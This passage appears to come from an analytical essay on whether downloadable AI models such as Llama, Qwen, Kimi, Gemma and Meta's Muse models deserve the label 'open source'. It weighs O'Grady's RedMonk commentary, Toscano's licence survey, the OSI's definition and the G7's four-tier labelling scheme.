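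The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Models that were on the European market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply. Meta may have hoped for an exemption when Willison wrote, but it can no longer expect one merely for calling Llama open source.

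### What evidence there is of dilution

In September 2023 the Changelog hosts asked O'Grady what would happen to the term "open source". He hoped it would survive, but said that if he had to bet, it would be "pretty damaged a couple years from now". His main reason was that Meta had more resources than the OSI. Meta could tell large numbers of journalists that Llama was open source, few of them had time to check, and the OSI had too little money and staff to correct them all. He did not say what would count as damage, so his prediction is hard to test.

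Restrictive terms spread quickly. Alibaba's first Qwen licence is dated 3 August 2023, the day of O'Grady's post and sixteen days after Meta announced Llama 2. Like Meta, Alibaba Cloud required large companies to ask permission, banned the use of outputs to improve other language models, and ended the licence of anyone who sued over the model. Its threshold for asking permission was stricter, at 100 million monthly users, with no fixed date for the count. The resemblance suggests that Alibaba borrowed from Meta, the kind of imitation O'Grady warned about.

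But some terms also became looser. Meta dropped its ban on using outputs in July 2024. Two months later, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024) replaced Alibaba's ban with a requirement to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen", while keeping the threshold. In August 2026 Alibaba released a smaller Qwen 3.8 model under the Apache licence and put commercial limits on the largest one. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, developers who build on the larger model and reach a $50 million trigger have to use Alibaba's paid service or negotiate.

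Moonshot moved in the other direction. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under what it called a modified MIT licence. The licence adds one condition, that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The condition requires credit and doesn't limit use, but it applies only to large businesses. Stef asked the OSI's discussion list about the licence in *A new kind of badgeware license?* and reported that some people thought it broke the Open Source Definition. O'Grady wrote for RedMonk in September 2026 that K2 was not open source despite its "MIT license branding". K3 kept the display rule and added the separate agreement for sellers of model access.

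These are only a few companies, though their models are widely used. Toscano (2025), a public policy student at Duke University whom the OSI was mentoring, looked at many more models in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Toscano searched Hugging Face for models with the word "open" in their names and descriptions, and recorded the licences of the 20,069 results. About 58% had no known licence, 23% had an Apache licence, 5% had an MIT licence, and roughly 3% had one of the Llama licences. By Jewitt and colleagues' count of 1.6 million models, the sample was closer to a hundredth of the site than to the tenth Toscano described. Toscano also acknowledged that the search had picked up models that did not belong.

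Toscano concluded that custom licences were becoming more common, especially for the leading companies' flagship models, but the study's monthly figures do not show this trend across the whole sample. In the first nine months of 2025, 235 new models had a Llama licence, compared with 192 in the same months of 2024. The number of new models under Apache rose much faster, from 1,235 to 2,085. The number of new models with a Llama licence also fell during 2025, from 188 in the first five months to 47 in the next four.

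These figures don't measure what developers believe about open source. Most of the models are adaptations of other models, and anyone who adapts Llama has to pass on Meta's terms, so a fall in Llama licences may mean only that fewer people were building on Llama. A model can also appear in a search for "open" without anyone having called it open source, and models with missing licences could have either kind of terms.

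To measure dilution, a researcher would have to collect announcements, model descriptions and press reports that use the phrase "open source", and check how many of the models have licences that fit the definition. Repeating the count each year would show whether the term was losing its meaning. Whitacre did part of this for the 1990s with counts from newsgroups, and Toscano planned to study how developers describe openness.

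O'Grady has some reason for hope, because Moonshot and Qwen, Alibaba's model team, both avoided the term "open source" for models whose licences did not fit it. Willison credited Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight", and Qwen's description of its largest Qwen 3.8 model used the phrases "open-model family" and "open release". But Moonshot tightened its terms even though it labelled K3 accurately, so protecting the meaning of "open source" may do little to stop the spread of restrictions.

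## What to call models released on Llama's terms

If "open source" is the wrong name for Llama, developers need another name for models that anyone can download but whose licences restrict some users. O'Grady found his first alternative in February 2024, when Google released Gemma, two small models meant to compete with Llama.

### Open but not open source

Google called Gemma "open" and said that it was not open source. The company credited the Open Source Definition, including its rule against discrimination, with making cooperation across the industry possible, but thought that existing open source concepts did not always fit AI. O'Grady praised the wording and pointed out that Google had lost nothing by it. Everyone understood that the models were available, and Google had not promised anything it could not deliver by calling them "open models".

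The example is weaker than he suggested, because The Verge called Gemma open source anyway, as he himself complained. Google may therefore have gained some benefit from the label without claiming it. Later figures support him better. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports that by April 2026 people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. None of those models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). Nobody knows how many more downloads a different name would have brought.

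Google then released Gemma 4 under the Apache licence on 2 April 2026, which removed the need for a careful name. It said developers could now build on the models without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

### Why O'Grady gave up on "open source AI"

In February 2024 O'Grady still assumed that the industry would work out what open source means for AI. By October he had changed his mind, and he argued in *The Narrows Bridge*, a post for RedMonk, that nobody should extend the term to AI at all. The post is named after a suspension bridge that collapsed in high winds four months after it opened. The OSI was about to publish its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), and he feared that it would fail as the bridge had.

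O'Grady was mainly worried about the Open Source Definition, which had served software well since 1998. He compared source code to apples and an AI model to an apple pie, because code is only one ingredient of a model. A definition that covered the whole model would need compromises, and people who lost faith in the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) might also lose faith in the older definition.

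The hardest compromise concerned training data. Purists held that a model is not open source if its developer withholds the data, because users do not get the freedoms that the original definition protects. The OSI answered that the AI researchers it had consulted thought the weights mattered more than the data. Legal obstacles also made some data hard to release, such as medical records used to train a model that detects cancer. The OSI therefore sorted data into four categories (open, public, obtainable and unshareable) and did not require developers to release all of it.

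O'Grady did not claim that the OSI was wrong, and he allowed that perhaps only two or three organisations in the world could rebuild a large model even with all its data. But he expected the OSI's critics to win, because they could say in one sentence that the new definition demanded less than the old, while the OSI needed several to explain its position. He quoted the political adage "If you're explaining, you're losing." He also doubted that a new definition would restrain Meta, which had ignored the existing one.

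O'Grady's alternative was to use a new name, as some software companies had done. Those companies had wanted "open source" to cover licences that protected them from competitors. The open source community refused, and the companies eventually adopted a separate label, "Fair Source".

O'Grady thought everyone could gain if AI developers did the same. Purists could keep the original definition intact for code, and Meta's defenders could no longer say that open AI had no accepted definition. People willing to compromise on data could write rules that vendors would adopt. Vendors would get nearly the same marketing benefit without the constant criticism, and the OSI could end a quarrel that had divided its members for more than a year. He cared little which name they chose, but mentioned "Public AI" and some version of "open model" or "open weights", though he relayed a warning that the latter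 might cause confusion.

The Fair Source precedent is weaker than it looks, because those companies took a new name when the community objected, whereas Meta met the same objection and kept using "open source". O'Grady admitted that a new term would work only with enough support. Meta had an alternative term available from the start. OpenUK, a British open technology organisation that partnered with Meta on the launch of Llama 2, backed the model as "open innovation", and wrote in July 2026 that it was "never open source". Meta's own announcement still called it open source.

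### The OSI's case for a definition

The OSI published the OSAID despite such doubts and still defends the idea behind it. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that people who have only the weights cannot properly study or modify a system. They inherit the developer's decisions about data and training, and may be unable to audit, improve or secure the model fully. Those decisions affect many users, because about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face. The OSI therefore wants developers to share code and information about the data, as well as use an approved licence.

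This is a good reason to give fuller releases a separate name, but not much of a reason to call them "open source AI", which was O'Grady's objection.

His forecast for the OSAID has held up well. In June 2026 he described its adoption as minimal, and OpenUK reported that it "did not gain support". The damage he feared to the older definition is less evident. When Google moved Gemma to the Apache licence, it advertised the licence's OSI approval.

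### The G7's four tiers

On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, approved a non-binding paper on how to describe open AI. The Open Source Initiative (2026) reported that its staff had spent three months helping to draft it. In the paper, the ministers ask anyone who calls an AI "open" to state which parts are available and whether restrictions apply. The word "open" by itself, as Google used it in 2024, would not have met that standard.

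The ministers also proposed four labels, from most to least open:

| Label | What the developer releases free of charge | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, deployment code, training code and all training data | Open source |
| Open Source AI | The same, except for data that it is legally or technically impossible to share, which the developer must describe in detail | Open source |
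| Open Weights AI | Weights and deployment code | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and deployment code | Restricts use, for instance by commercial, geographical or use-case limits |

Llama 4 is Weights Available AI. It has all three kinds of restriction that the ministers mention. The user threshold is a commercial restriction, the European exclusion is a geographical one, and the acceptable use policy limits use cases.

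DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its main models under an open source licence. O'Grady noted for RedMonk that it had also published code for reinforcement learning, one stage of training, and scripts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It had not published the full training code, which a higher tier would require, so its models are Open Weights AI. IBM's Granite models are in the same tier because IBM documents its training in detail but does not publish the code.

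OLMo, from the American research institute AI2, comes with its weights, code and training data. It belongs in the top tier if the licences on all three count as open source.

The labels apply to individual releases, not to whole families of models. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest planned version of Llama 4, so Behemoth does not qualify even for the lowest tier. The table also excludes Meta's most advanced model in October 2026, Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

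Some licences may fall between the tiers. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects, wrote OpenMDW because it thought software licences suited models badly. It submitted version 1.1 to the OSI in mid-August 2026. By then the licence covered 19 NVIDIA models and others from IBM, Poolside and the Chinese institute BAAI. The OSI had not ruled by 3 September, when O'Grady wrote for RedMonk that the discussion had passed 90 messages and that concerns about the licence's triggers and definitions might prevent its approval. If the OSI approves the licence, the models it covers can be called Open Weights AI. If the OSI rejects it for a reason other than a restriction on use, neither of the lower two labels clearly fits. This is because the G7 refers readers to the lists of the OSI and the GNU project for recognised licences, but reserves "Weights Available" for licences that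 restrict use.

### How O'Grady read the G7 paper

O'Grady welcomed the paper in June 2026. In his view, the ministers had in effect proposed replacing "open source AI" with "open weights". He acknowledged that two of the four labels contain the words "open source", but asked whether a definition matters if no major competitive model meets it. He wrote that the "best possible outcome" could be for "open source" to end up describing only source code. Vendors could then advertise their openness under another name, and their restrictions would no longer make the meaning of "open source" less clear.

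That is a reading of the paper's likely effect, and the text gives it limited support. O'Grady thought the ministers had implicitly rejected existing definitions. They did call the meaning of open source AI contested, but the OSI says the "Open Source AI" tier broadly follows the OSAID. The G7 is stricter than the OSAID about when a developer may withhold training data, and asks for a description only of the missing data. O'Grady's summary, that this tier "may or may not include training data", makes the data sound optional.

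His approval is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2024, when he argued that the market cannot appreciate nuance and that there was "essentially no chance" of people correctly interpreting licences that depend on levels. The G7 proposed four levels. In June he conceded that it was unclear whether the industry could adapt to a sliding scale, but thought it had no choice after two years without a consensus. He may be right about the lack of a consensus, but his 2024 objection still applies to the four levels.

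### RedMonk's counts

To show that the upper tiers were nearly empty, O'Grady reused a sample he had built for RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (May 2026), which compared closed and open models on six standard tests. He added a few models for the June post and sorted the whole sample by licence.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tracked | 68 | 96 |
| Closed | 28 | About 47 |
| Open in some form | 40 | About 49 (51%) |
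| Restrictive licence | 20 | Not given |
| OSI-approved licence | 20 | Not given |
| Either open source tier | 0 | Not given |

The count of zero shows only that no leading model in O'Grady's sample qualified for the upper tiers. He knew of models that come with data, code and weights, and named OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, but he left them out because they were not competitive with the others.

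The open share fell from 59% to 51% in three months, but that doesn't show that the industry is becoming more closed. If RedMonk only added models and removed none, about 19 of the 28 additions were closed, which could reflect its choice of models as easily as a change in the market. The open share also depends on which countries the models come from. In the May sample, 64% of the 42 American models were closed, while all 17 Chinese models were open in some form.

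The even split between restrictive and approved licences in O'Grady's sample has a little outside support. The OSI, citing a Mozilla report, wrote that five of the ten most-used models had an approved licence. Both samples are small, and O'Grady counted each model equally, however many people use it.

In the May post, O'Grady also found that restricted models performed no better than those with approved licences. On a programming test, IBM's Granite 4.1, with 30 billion weights, matched a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion. O'Grady disclosed that IBM is a RedMonk client, and Granite had the advantage of being almost two years newer. He warned that developers usually report their own scores and that test questions can leak into training data.

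By September the finding looked dated, because Kimi K3, which has a restrictive licence, had come third on a test of repairing real software, behind closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the strongest downloadable models carry restrictions, developers have more need of a name that makes the restrictions clear.

### Two meanings of "open weight"

"Open weight" does not reliably indicate that a model's licence restricts use, because O'Grady and the G7 have applied the term to opposite groups of models. In his May post, O'Grady used it for models that are mostly open but restrict use, with Llama as the most common example. He described this usage as an emerging industry consensus, and called models with OSI-approved licences "fully open". Two weeks later, the G7 used "Open Weights" for models with open source licences. The G7 paper does not mention Llama, but by its definitions Llama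 is "Weights Available".

In June, O'Grady followed the G7's use of "open weight". In September he used the term more loosely for any model with downloadable weights, including Llama and the first Kimi K2. His "open-weight models" can therefore refer to the restricted half of his sample, the unrestricted half or both, depending on the month he was writing.

The looser sense is the most natural, since it describes what people can download, but it leaves out the licence. "Weights available" is the better name for Llama because it avoids the word "open" and matches "source available", which programmers already use for code with similar restrictions. However, few people seem to use it outside the G7 paper.

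### Meta's models after Llama

Meta now has models on both sides of the G7's line. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026 and that Zuckerberg promised new open source models in the Muse family.

The first of these was Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that Meta distilled from Muse and released under the Apache licence on 10 August. People could download the weights from the first day, although O'Grady wrote in September that Meta had announced them as "coming soon". Hugging Face (2026) announced that day that the model was available on its site, and NVIDIA (2026) gives the same release date. By 23 August, Meta's Hugging Face page for Glimmer showed about 521,000 downloads.

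Glimmer passes the licence test that O'Grady applied to Llama in 2023. By the G7's standard, it is Open Weights AI unless Meta also publishes the training code and data. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, described Glimmer as "open-source". That description is defensible under O'Grady's 2023 test, though he would now use the term only for code.

When O'Grady wrote on 3 September, Meta had not yet released the larger model it had promised. Meta had said in August that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirmed. The model has 816 billion weights and is covered by Meta's own Muse Model License. Meta wrote that the licence's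 commercial terms "allow many developers to use the model for free".

"Many" does not mean all, so Muse Spark Open appears to belong with Llama under "Weights Available". Meta calls it "open-weight", which is accurate in the loose sense but wrong in the G7's. The term is still better than what Meta called Llama, because it doesn't imply that the model meets the Open Source Definition. The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, mentions the conditions.

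Others have been slower to change how they describe Llama. Ars Technica still referred to "the open source Llama model family" in April 2026, and in August Hugging Face called Glimmer great news from the "OGs of open source LLMs", meaning the originals.
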